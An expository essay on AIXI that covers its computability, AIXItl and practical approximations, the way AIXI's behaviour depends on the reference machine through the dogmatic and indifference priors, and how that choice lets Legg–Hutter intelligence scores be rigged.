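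An infinite lifetime causes a further problem under the definition in Hutter's 2005 book. That definition uses the expected total reward over *m* steps as *m* grows, but counts only futures in which the environment is still producing percepts at step *m*. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another gives 0.01, followed by zeros forever. An agent that follows this definition takes the 0.01, because the reward of 1 is not counted once *m* passes the step at which the environment ends. Looking further ahead can therefore lower an action's value as well as raise it, which makes the value harder to compute.

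*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter 2017; journal version 2018) counts every reward when it arrives. An agent that counts rewards this way takes the reward of 1. The results also no longer differ between finite and infinite lifetimes.

| Agent | Exact best action | Action within a fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never falls silent | Δ₂ | Computable |
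| AIXI with a finite lifetime, or an infinite one with every reward counted | At most Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with an infinite lifetime, as defined in 2005 | At most Δ₄; above Δ₂ on some reference machines | At most Δ₃; above Δ₂ on some reference machines |

If an agent already knows its environment, an ordinary program can compute near-optimal actions for it, though perhaps very slowly. No such program can do this for AIXI, because AIXI has to learn about its environment by weighing every possible program.

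In 2012 Hutter wrote that AIXI's actions, for a finite lifetime, are limit-computable from the equation. Later results correct this, because guesses at the exact action may never settle if actions tie for best. The expected rewards are still limit-computable, and so is choosing an action within any fixed error of the best. For a method that covers every lifetime, the best proven upper bound is Δ₃, one level higher than Hutter stated.

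Both papers on AIXI state in their abstracts that AIXI is not limit-computable, but their theorems prove this only for an infinite lifetime under the 2005 definition, and only on specially built reference machines. For the finite-lifetime agent in Hutter's 2012 article, they show that on some machines it could tell which programs halt, but a limit-computable agent can do that too. These theorems therefore leave open whether the finite-lifetime agent's exact actions are limit-computable.

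### AIXItl

A limit-computable agent's current guess could stay wrong for an arbitrarily long time, and nobody would be able to tell. Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, which always finishes its calculation. It considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and run for at most *t* steps per action.

In AIXItl these programs are candidate policies rather than hypotheses about the environment, as they are in AIXI. Each candidate reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward still to come. A bad program could be selected by printing an enormous estimate, so AIXItl accepts only programs for which it can prove that the estimate never exceeds the expected reward under the universal mixture ξ. AIXItl doesn't have to compute ξ, because a proof can show that an expected reward is at least 0.6 without finding its exact value.

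Before its first action, AIXItl searches through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs proved to give valid estimates. At each step it runs all of these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. That program may differ from step to step, so each program has to give valid estimates after every history, including histories that its own choices would never have produced.

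Each action takes time of the order of 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*. There are more than 10<sup>30</sup> programs of up to 100 bits, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters. If most of them passed, a computer running a billion billion of them per second would need tens of thousands of years to choose one action. The search for proofs requires further computation, which grows exponentially with the permitted length of the proofs.

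Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof, but this compares the rewards programs estimate, not the rewards they would earn. An excellent chess program might have no proof that it will win anything. It could still compete with an estimate of zero, which is always valid if rewards can't be negative, but it would lose to any program with a positive estimate.

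AIXItl also uses up to 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as much computation per action as the programs it outperforms, so its optimality doesn't help an agent limited to *t* computation steps per action choose what to do.

### Approximations that run on real computers

The best-known practical approximation is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published in 2011. It replaces the universal mixture with context tree weighting, a data-compression method that predicts each bit from the most recent ones and averages over many rules for how far back to look. It also samples possible futures instead of searching them all, a technique that had recently improved computer Go. The same agent learned to play tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

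Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned the hundreds of other arcade games of the 1980s in this way, and he thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might do it. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which is based on neural networks rather than MC-AIXI-CTW, beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set.

Other early approximations were narrower. A brute-force version of AIXI is feasible for small repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Another method samples programs at random, favoring shorter ones, instead of summing over all of them.

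Wyeth's August 2026 essay *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, based on work with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter, improves the ideal that practical methods approximate. It proves that a predictor can be limit-computable without including any hypotheses that stop making predictions. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that this was impossible for this type of mixture. The problem is difficult because no program can list exactly those programs that compute probabilities that always add up to 1.

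Wyeth repairs faulty programs instead of removing them. His algorithm treats a program's outputs as increasingly precise estimates of probabilities and checks in stages whether the estimates are consistent. If it finds a contradiction, or the program stops producing estimates, the algorithm keeps the finitely many constraints it already has and fills in the remaining probabilities by a fixed rule. It leaves correct programs unchanged.

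The algorithm can never rule out that the next stage will reveal a fault, so its answers are provisional, but they converge. Leike and Hutter's negative result still holds because it concerns the mixture left after removing programs that stop producing output, whereas Wyeth's repairs produce a mixture with different weights.

If AIXI used this mixture, nobody would have to decide whether missing probability means death or ignorance. Wyeth thinks the result also weakens the case for treating Solomonoff's prior as the one natural choice. Like Solomonoff's method, the new mixture does better than every computable predictor in the long run, but Solomonoff's method does better than the new mixture on some sequences. Wyeth's proof concerns prediction, so it doesn't solve the problem of tied actions. It also doesn't limit how long the predictions take to become accurate.

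### Whether a complete theory has to cover limited computation

AIXI's equation assumes that the agent finishes its calculation before each action, however long it takes. A real agent has to decide whether to keep thinking or act now, and the equation doesn't help with that decision.

We can define the best agent for a given computer as the program with the highest expected reward under the universal mixture, counting time spent thinking as time spent doing nothing. Such a program exists because only finitely many programs fit in the computer's memory. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed a similar idea in 1995 under the name "bounded optimality".

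This definition is as fully specified as AIXI, but it doesn't help with the hard part, which is finding the program. A useful theory would also have to explain which calculations are worth doing, using principles that hold for many computers and tasks.

In February 2026 Wyeth and several commenters on his essay *We are confused about agency* debated whether such a theory exists. The title is a slogan common among researchers influenced by MIRI, who often use it to argue for delaying AI development until mathematicians understand agency better. Wyeth thought the slogan was about 65% likely to be wrong. He compared agency to biological life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but also a great variety of mechanisms. He argued that economics, statistics, game theory and related fields probably already contain most of the concepts a theory of agency needs.

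A commenter replied that the slogan means the current theory, expected utility maximization, has anomalies that point to a better one, not that researchers lack a theory. In the commenter's analogy, someone before Einstein could have defended the existing ideas of space and time by pointing to all the equations that used them successfully, and would have been mistaken.

Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents and that he did not expect "a very clean theory for bounded agents". He thought different theories might describe different aspects of agents with limited computing power, and he saw no reason to assume that a single elegant theory unites them, as one might in physics.

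Another reply was that flaws in a theory usually do mean that a better one can be found, and not only in physics. The reply included a test: a theory of limited agents should become the theory of unlimited agents as the limit on computation rises. Wyeth pointed out that any clean theory would have to pass this test, but that the test doesn't show such a theory exists.

Wyeth is right about the logic, and Leike and Hutter's results show that the test is also easy to pass. Their ε-optimal version of AIXI yields a series of agents with limited computation. The agent with a budget of *k* steps takes the action the anytime algorithm returns after *k* steps. For any given history, these agents eventually settle on a nearly best action as *k* grows. But the action may be terrible for any particular budget, so the series doesn't show how to use a limited budget well.

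The analogy with Einstein is also weak for computation. As Wyeth noted, Einstein started from a specific problem: the constant speed of light conflicted with the existing theory. AIXI's incomputability is a proven property of an agent that follows expected utility theory perfectly. It doesn't contradict what the theory says about ideal agents, but it shows that the theory is incomplete as a guide for real ones.

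Wyeth's prediction has less support than his criticism. He cited intuitions from theoretical computer science but did not explain them in the exchange. One result that supports him is Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is another that is far faster on almost all inputs. A general theory of the best use of computation therefore can't assume that a best program always exists. But for a fixed computer and a fixed prior, there is a best program, or several that tie, so the theorem does not rule out every clean theory.

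Some evidence suggests that limits on computation can also lead to tidy results. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* uses computable analysis, a branch of mathematics, to extend the theory of ideal belief to more realistic reasoners. Philosophers have long debated whether a rational person's probabilities must add up correctly over infinite lists of possibilities or only over finite ones. The paper argues that agents with limited means cannot choose the weaker requirement, because no program can compute probabilities that add up only over finite lists. This clarifies the theory of belief, but it covers only whether a program can compute something, not how long the computation takes.

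Another critic accepted that there may be no elegant and complete theory of limited agents but still expected a much deeper understanding of them. The critic gave the example of a laptop's operating system, which needs a lot of irreducible detail to deal with the keyboard, screen and memory but is built on principles and is far easier to understand than a pile of machine code. A different commenter wanted to be able to design an agent the way a nuclear engineer designs a power plant, knowing its output and how it might fail. Wyeth did not object to that aim but thought it could be met without a unified theory, since engineers routinely combine several partial ones.

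## Case 2: a prior that makes AIXI follow any chosen policy

Hutter described AIXI as a parameter-free theory, although someone has to choose the reference machine in its equation. The description is fair only if agents built on different machines would behave in much the same way. Something like this is true for prediction, but Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that it is false for action.

### Why the choice of machine seemed harmless

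Since an interpreter lets either of two universal machines, U and V, run the other's programs, switching between them changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant:

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The constant *c* depends on the two machines but not on the object *x*. This is the invariance theorem.

It protects prediction because the bound on a predictor's errors is proportional to Kolmogorov complexity. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, a *c* of 1,000 bits at most doubles the bound on ξ's total squared error, from about 347 to about 693. Both bounds are finite, so the predictions become accurate either way.

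*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) shows how much the initial probabilities on two machines can differ. If we toss a coin a million times and call the record *s*, the probability of *s* on an ordinary machine is almost certainly around 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. We can then build a machine that prints *s* when its input is 0, and otherwise drops a leading 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. On this machine the probability of *s* is more than one half. A predictor that uses it still loses very little. It predicts *s* at first, but the first digit that differs from *s* eliminates the special program, and every other program is only one bit longer than on the ordinary machine.

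*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that, for this reason, specialists in algorithmic information theory have treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for every universal machine. However, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that the theorem falls far short of showing that two machines yield the same predictions, and describes the choice of machine as a widely recognized challenge to Solomonoff's theory.

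The constant also matters more for predictors that only approximate ξ. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on data from one machine and tested on data from another. The bound on its errors keeps the same form and doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, but it may multiply the remaining training error by up to about 4<sup>*c*</sup>. If *c* is only 10 bits, that factor is about a million.

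### Why acting is different

An agent's beliefs determine which actions it takes, and it sees only the results of those actions, whereas a predictor sees the next digit whatever it believes.

In the lever example, program A is 2 bits long and gives a reward only for the left lever, while program B is 3 bits long and gives a larger reward for the right. On a slightly different machine, B might take 4 bits. Its weight is then 1/16 against 1/4 for A, so the probabilities are 4/5 for A and 1/5 for B. With three steps left, pulling right first is worth 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 3 = 1.4, while pulling left every time is still worth 1.5, so the extra bit changes AIXI's choice from right to left.

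The agent then pulls left three times and gets 0.5 each time. Both programs predict this, so their probabilities stay at 4/5 and 1/5. If B is the true program, the agent earns 1.5 when it could have earned 3, and it never sees evidence of its mistake.

A theorem in Hutter's 2005 book guarantees that AIXI learns to predict how much reward its own policy will bring, but no such theorem covers the actions it doesn't take.

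The agent would overcome this bias if it lived longer. It loses at most one pull's reward by trying the right lever, and the possible gain grows with the number of pulls left. Trying it is worthwhile whenever the number of pulls left exceeds the odds in favor of A, which are 4 to 1 here. But each extra bit in B doubles those odds. If B were 20 bits longer than A, the agent would need more than a million pulls.

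The invariance theorem gives agents only a weak guarantee. Changing the machine adds a limited number of errors to prediction, but it can reduce an agent's expected reward by a large factor. Suppose the interpreters between two machines are 10 bits long in each direction and rewards are never negative. An environment's weight can then differ between the machines by a factor of up to 2<sup>10</sup>, and so can a policy's expected reward. An AIXI built for one machine is therefore guaranteed only 2<sup>−20</sup>, about a millionth, of the best expected reward under the other machine's prior.

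### The dogmatic prior

In the lever example, the agent risks only the reward from one pull by experimenting. Leike and Hutter constructed a prior under which an experiment puts all future reward at risk, so a longer life doesn't make experimenting more worthwhile.

For any computable policy P, such as "always pull the left lever", there is an environment ν that enforces it. As long as every action matches P, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as the universal mixture ξ. After the first action that doesn't match, it gives a reward of 0 and a blank observation forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". A program can implement ν by feeding coin flips to the original reference machine to generate percepts, and running P to check each action, so ν is one of AIXI's hypotheses.

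The next step is to mix ν with ξ, using a small positive number ε:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every environment keeps at least a fraction ε/2 of its old weight, so none drops to zero and ξ′ is still a universal mixture. An agent that maximizes expected reward under ξ′ is therefore still an AIXI agent.

Suppose this agent has obeyed P throughout a history *h*. Because ν and ξ gave *h* the same probability, ξ(*h*), Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged:

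$$\text{weight of } \nu \text{ after } h = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi(h)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

If ε is 0.1, the threat of hell starts with a weight of about 0.91 and still has that weight after a million steps of following the chosen policy.

The values of obeying and deviating can now be compared on a scale where 1 means a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose that obeying P is worth 0.3 under ξ. It is then worth 0.3 under ν and under the new mixture too, because ξ and ν are identical for an obedient agent. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so under the mixture it is worth at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091, and the agent obeys. In general, deviating is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε, so P's action is the only optimal one whenever obeying P is worth more than ε under ξ.

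If the agent disobeyed once and received anything but the blank percept, that would rule out ν and show that the threat was empty. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ the dogmatic prior because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

The ideology can be very bad. Suppose the task is to predict binary digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and P gets only every third digit right. P earns an average of 1/3, so with a small enough ε, AIXI also gets two thirds of the digits wrong and does worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter mention that an agent looking only one step ahead does learn to predict the sequence. Once it can foresee that P's next guess will be wrong, it expects almost no reward from obeying P at that step, so it has little to lose by trying the other digit.

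The theorem guarantees that the agent follows P only while doing so is worth more than ε, which suggests that people could make it abandon P by withholding reward. A commenter in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, imagined an AIXI that only outputs "I am stupid". If its operators kept giving it a reward of 0, it would eventually risk doing something else. But the commenter noted that if ε were small enough, an occasional accidental reward, perhaps caused by a cosmic ray, might keep it following P.

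Leike and Hutter also prove that, for any fixed number of steps, a small enough ε makes AIXI obey P for that long, whatever rewards arrive. Only finitely many histories of that length exist, and after each one, obeying P still has some positive expected reward under ξ, so any ε below the smallest of these values works. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the fixed number of steps can be its whole life. P then doesn't even have to be computable, because a finite table can list all its actions. Every policy for such an agent is therefore AIXI's policy on some reference machine.

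According to Leike and Hutter, the problem affects Bayesian agents in general, not just AIXI, if the designer can reweight the prior freely. They mention one exception, an agent that considers only worlds where it can recover from any mistake and that looks further ahead as it gets older.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion didn't see why the agent's behavior was a problem, because obeying is sensible if disobedience very probably leads to hell. The commenter is right about the decision, since AIXI is Bayes-optimal under whatever prior it has. The mistake is the 91%, which no evidence supports. Another commenter compared the situation to a society that believes the sun will not rise unless it sacrifices a person, and has neither proof of this nor a safe way to check.

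### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction makes every policy equally good. Suppose an agent has two actions and lives for *m* steps. Their machine treats the first *m* bits of each program as a mask. At each step where the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

With two levers and three steps, there are eight masks, from 000 to 111, all with equal weight. Whether the agent pulls left three times or pulls right, left, right, the rest of the program receives each of the eight possible sequences of pulls with probability 1/8. The agent can't work out the mask as it goes along, because the bit for one step contains no information about the bit for the next. All policies therefore have the same expected reward and the same Legg–Hutter intelligence, so AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it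 breaks ties.

This machine is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. Every program on it is longer than *m* bits, and the proof no longer works if the agent lives for more than *m* steps. Solomonoff's method has a similar short-term weakness: if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than *m* bits, its first *m* predictions could all be wrong. But Solomonoff's predictor eventually recovers, while an agent with a dogmatic prior may never recover.

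### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter consider both machines unnatural, so the obvious reply is to use a natural one. In the LessWrong discussion, someone suggested an ordinary programming language such as C++, "without adding any specific weirdness". Others also suspected that only a language designed to cause the problem would cause it, but nobody had a proof.

One possible test of naturalness is the length of the interpreters between a machine and some ordinary machine U. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for their constructions:

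| Prior | Extra bits to run U's programs on the bad machine | Extra bits to run the bad machine's programs on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | *m* | K(U) + K(*m*) + a constant |
| Dogmatic | About log₂(1/ε) | K(U) + K(P) + K(ε) + a constant |

The test works well against the indifference prior, whose machine adds a million bits to every ordinary program for an agent that lives a million steps. But with an ε of 0.1, the dogmatic machine adds only about four bits, and if P is as simple as "always pull the left lever", the interpreter in the other direction is short as well. Interpreters between real programming languages are many thousands of bits long, so a limit that allows those languages would probably allow this machine too. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that someone has to choose U before anyone can apply the test.

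Müller tried to avoid this circularity by comparing all universal machines with each other. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. The machine with the million coin tosses can emulate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine needs all million digits of *s* to emulate that machine.

He turned this into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine, which receives a random bit. From then on, that machine behaves like some other machine, and the walk moves to that other machine. If one of the two possible bits would lead to a machine that is no longer universal, the walk takes the other bit. The walk easily gets from the coin-toss machine to the ordinary one but hardly ever gets back. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would form a stationary distribution, and each machine would have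 a natural weight that did not depend on the starting point.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines in which the first reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. If all the bits a machine reads are zeros, it turns into an ordinary machine. Otherwise, it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. These chances shrink so fast that a walk that starts at the first machine has about a 29% chance of never leaving. Müller compared the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

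Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but no such set is uniquely natural. Renaming the outputs of all the machines by a computable rule gives a different set that qualifies equally well. For example, a physicist who describes a gas as a string of digits can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and the complexity of the string depends on this choice. Müller argued that every attempt to eliminate machine-dependence will run into the same ambiguity.

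Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter are slightly more hopeful in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). They observe that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a code for writing other machines as strings. They think it is easier to argue that a code is natural, but they don't claim this solves the problem.

Another idea is to average over all the machines instead of choosing one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies a predictor that does this and can update the machines' weights as it sees more data. Young proves that averaging gives exactly the same set of priors as picking a single machine. Averaging therefore doesn't remove the choice, because someone has to set the weights, and some weights give a dogmatic prior. The theorem also applies to a suggestion from the LessWrong discussion, to put a simple prior over all possible priors and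 update it on the evidence. Updating can reduce the weight of a machine that predicts badly, but a dogmatic machine predicts an obedient agent's experience very well.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on one minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. They could still use their favorite languages by counting the interpreters as background knowledge. If the shared machine keeps the constants in the proofs small, the specific choice matters little. But those proofs are about learning from data. Agreeing on a machine would make "AIXI" refer to a single agent, but it would not show that this agent explores sensibly.

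### A supervised learning phase

Even if nobody can identify a good prior, training might repair a bad one. A commenter on LessWrong denied that a correct prior exists and proposed a phase of "pure learning", in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try many different actions. One forced deviation is enough to overcome the dogmatic prior above, because the agent sees that hell doesn't follow. The commenter expected all universal priors to lead to the same result after a long enough learning phase, though an absurd prior would need an extremely long one.

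Another commenter asked how the operator would know when to stop. The prior might give a large weight to a world just like ours, except that many good things happen if the sun blows up, and no learning phase could safely test this.

Leike and Hutter's construction also adapts to any learning phase whose length, *T* steps, is fixed in advance. Suppose ν punishes disobedience only after step *T*. It then assigns the same probabilities as ξ to everything that happens during training, whatever the operator does, so its weight is still 0.91 when training ends. An operator who knew about this threat could continue training past step *T*, but under another universal prior the threat would start even later.

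The critic argued that an agent with a good prior will explore as much as it should without being forced, while forced exploration may not be enough for an agent with a bad prior. A forced exploration phase would be useful for "semi-good" priors that reliably become good after a certain amount of training, but the critic knew of no proposal for such a prior. The first commenter replied that even an agent with the correct prior could not work out all its consequences at once, so it would in effect start with a different prior and still need to learn.

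*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea formally. Its agent resembles AIXI but sometimes explores by letting a mentor act in its place. This exploration takes up on the order of *T*<sup>2/3</sup> log *T* of the first *T* steps, a share that shrinks as *T* grows. The agent also gives control to a mentor whenever its own prospects look bad enough. Here the fear of hell is a safety feature. The prior never rules out that an unprecedented event will bring the lowest possible reward from then on, so the agent defers to the mentor in unfamiliar situations. The performance guarantee still depends on the weight that the prior gives to the true environment, and therefore on the reference machine.

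### Other arguments for simplicity

The dogmatic prior works by assigning a short program to a contrived environment. An independent argument for what counts as simple might rule out that assignment.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) acknowledges that someone could choose a programming language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. It studies simplicity in neural networks instead, and shows that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small already strongly favors algorithmically simple functions. This may help explain why trained networks generalize well. The result doesn't identify a natural reference machine, because Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a machine.

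*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) justifies trading some fit for simplicity without using a universal prior. It relies on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule that fits a sample will also fit new data. But the justification is relative to the statistician's choice of model. According to the paper, this makes it hard to defend a preference for simplicity without assuming it from the start.

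*Solomonoff induction* questions whether simplicity contributes anything even to prediction. The distinctive advantage of Solomonoff's method is its reliability for every computable source, and it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to that. But AIXI's usual prior and the dogmatic prior both cover every computable environment, so coverage alone can't make an agent reliable. The relative weights the prior gives those environments determine what AIXI will try.

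An agent could also avoid assigning a single probability to danger. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests such an agent on a simulated gambling task in which the world may be safe or may contain a trap. The Bayesian agents needed a probability that the world was risky, which was set accurately at 0.99 in one condition and badly wrong at 0.01 in another. The infra-Bayesian agent used no such probability and planned for the worst case. This made it robust to a mistaken prior about traps, but it did substantially worse than the Bayesian agents in a relatively safe setting.

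Planning for the worst case would not help against a dogmatic prior. If the agent considered hell possible, the threat of it could deter the agent even if the prior gave hell only a tiny weight.

### What AIXIs on different machines have in common

*Realism about the external world* also bases its theory on universal machines, and it counts as a prediction only what holds for every choice of machine. Some known results about AIXI meet this standard. On every machine, AIXI is incomputable and learns to predict the results of its own policy. If two AIXIs on different machines followed the same policy, they would come to agree on how much reward it yields.

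But the rule alone doesn't determine specific actions. If an agent has a finite lifetime, then for every possible first action there is a machine on which that action is the only optimal one. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Solomonoff's predictions can reasonably be called "essentially unique" in the long run, but AIXI is a family of agents, one for each machine, that can behave in completely different ways.

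Genewein and colleagues write that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" and follows from first principles. This is a fair description of the prior's general form, but not of the reference machine that determines the program lengths, which is a parameter of the theory. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) describes the prior's dependence on the machine as useful, because designers can use it to supply prior information and reduce the training the agent needs.

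It may not even be desirable for AIXI to act the same way on every machine. A commenter on LessWrong imagined two theories of physics that both fit every observation so far, and an experiment that would distinguish them but destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable that theory is, and since the existing evidence fits both, the prior has to determine that probability.

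## Case 3: an intelligence score that can rank almost any policy near the top

Legg–Hutter intelligence compares agents using the weights in AIXI's prior. Shane Legg and Hutter intended it as a single scale for people, animals and machines. But like AIXI, the score depends on the choice of reference machine, and a suitable choice can put almost any policy near the top.

### From a sentence to a formula

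An IQ score compares a person with other people, which works badly for machines that keep improving. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for an absolute measure instead. They condensed many existing definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

They then gave each part of the sentence a mathematical form. Achieving goals means collecting reward. The range of environments is every computable one whose total reward can't exceed 1, a limit that saves anyone from having to choose a discount rate. Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so simpler ones count more:

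$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Υ (upsilon) is the score of policy π, and *V* is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ.

The weighting is meant to favor agents that prefer simple explanations, as ordinary intelligence tests do. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers, but its next value is 58. A test would mark 58 wrong even though it follows a valid pattern.

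An intelligent choice can turn out badly in a particular environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says "yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. The sum that gives the intelligence score includes such environments, but Legg and Hutter expected simpler ones to outweigh them.

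The lever example shows how the score works and how it depends on the machine. Suppose an agent has one pull and no evidence yet. As before, program A gives 0.5 for left and nothing for right, B gives 0.5 for left and 1 for right, and C gives nothing for either.

| Policy | Score if A has 2 bits and B has 3 | Score if A has 3 bits and B has 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull left | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Pull right | 0.125 | 0.250 |

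Swapping the two lengths reverses the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of machine could do this, although they also listed objectivity among the score's properties. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. They argued that the score ranks some basic agents sensibly. For example, a program that remembers which action brought the most reward after each observation should score higher than the chess computer Deep Blue, which can only play chess.

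### Why AIXI comes first

A policy's score is the reward that the universal mixture ξ predicts for it before the first step. AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes this prediction, so it has the highest possible score whenever AIXI and the score use the same prior. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter constructed in his 2005 book to reflect AIXI's equations. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes AIXI as achieving the highest score "per definition".

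AIXI's top score is very weak evidence that it is a good agent, because the test was designed around AIXI.

Using many environments is also less of a safeguard than it seems. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that, under weak technical conditions, any score of this type equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor. That environment randomly picks one of the original environments at the start, with probabilities set by the weights, and the agent then interacts with the one picked. Changing the reference machine changes these probabilities, and a machine can make one environment almost certain to be picked.

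### Heaven and hell

Leike and Hutter give a simple example of such a lottery. They use discounted rewards and a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every step. In their environment ν, the agent's first action decides everything. Action α leads to heaven, a reward of 1 forever, and action β leads to hell, a reward of 0 forever. They then give ν almost all the weight:

$$\xi' = 0.999\,\nu + 0.001\,\xi$$

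A policy that starts with α gets 0.999 × 1 from ν plus a small positive amount from ξ, so it scores above 0.999. A policy that starts with β gets nothing from ν and less than 0.001 from ξ, so no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

An agent that takes α and then tries to lose as much reward as possible scores higher than one that takes β and then acts perfectly in every other environment. Yet ξ′ is a legitimate universal mixture, because it still gives every computable environment some weight. Reducing the ordinary weights to a thousandth of their original values has the same effect as making every ordinary program about ten bits longer.

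### Scoring well with a finite table

AIXI is incomputable, so no program can reach the top score exactly. But Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any score that a policy attains, including AIXI's.

The proof relies on discounting. If each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, all the rewards after step 44 carry less than 1% of the total weight. A program can store the policy's action for every history up to step 44 in a table and then repeat any fixed action, and its score will differ from the original policy's by less than 0.01. With only two possible percepts, the table would have about 18 trillion entries. As in Case 1, such a table exists for AIXI even though nobody has a general way to fill it in.

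Philosophers have raised a similar objection to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges can't tell its conversation from a person's. An enormous table of prepared answers could pass without any real understanding. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent works inside if it performs well in a wide range of environments. A table that covers the first 44 steps does perform well on a test that gives later steps almost no weight.

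### Three ways to rig the ranking

Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on the test built on another. This conflicts with Hutter's 2012 statement that AIXI was "essentially uniquely defined", which would mean that AIXIs built on different machines should at least get similar scores.

A policy that calculates like AIXI but minimizes reward gets the lowest score. By the table argument, some computable policy P scores almost as low. The dogmatic prior from Case 2, which makes hell the likely result of disobedience, can make an AIXI follow P for as many steps as matter to the score. That AIXI then scores almost as low as possible on the original test.

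The tester can also leave AIXI alone and change the test. For any AIXI, the tester notes its first action, builds an environment in which that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, and gives that environment a weight of 0.999. AIXI now scores at most 0.001. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses its first action by tossing a coin scores about 0.5. The environment is computable even though AIXI is not, because the environment's program contains only AIXI's first action.

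Finally, any computable policy, even "do nothing", can come within any chosen margin of the top score if the tester scores agents using the dogmatic prior for that policy. For "do nothing", the best agent under this prior does nothing for as long as its actions can noticeably affect its score, so an agent that always does nothing scores almost as well.

This method works by lowering the competitors' scores, just as the dogmatic prior in Case 2 left the value of obeying at 0.3 but cut the value of deviating to at most 0.091. A cruder method uses heaven and hell, and it works even for incomputable policies. If a policy's first action leads to heaven, the policy scores above 0.999, but so does every other policy with the same first action.

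Nobody would choose these machines in good faith, but they matter because the formula requires only that the machine be universal, and they are. More data corrects the problem in prediction but not here, because the score uses the weights from before the first percept arrives.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggest that AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could first train on sample environments. This training would help an agent that explores the samples, but an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might get a modest reward in each one by following P and never discover that another action yields more.

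### Treating reward and punishment alike

One proposal restricts the choice of machine by requiring symmetry between reward and punishment. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow rewards from −1 to 1 and define a dual for every environment, in which each reward has the opposite sign. Every agent also has a dual, which acts as the agent would if the rewards it received had the opposite sign. If an agent earns 0.6 in some environment, its dual earns −0.6 in the dual environment.

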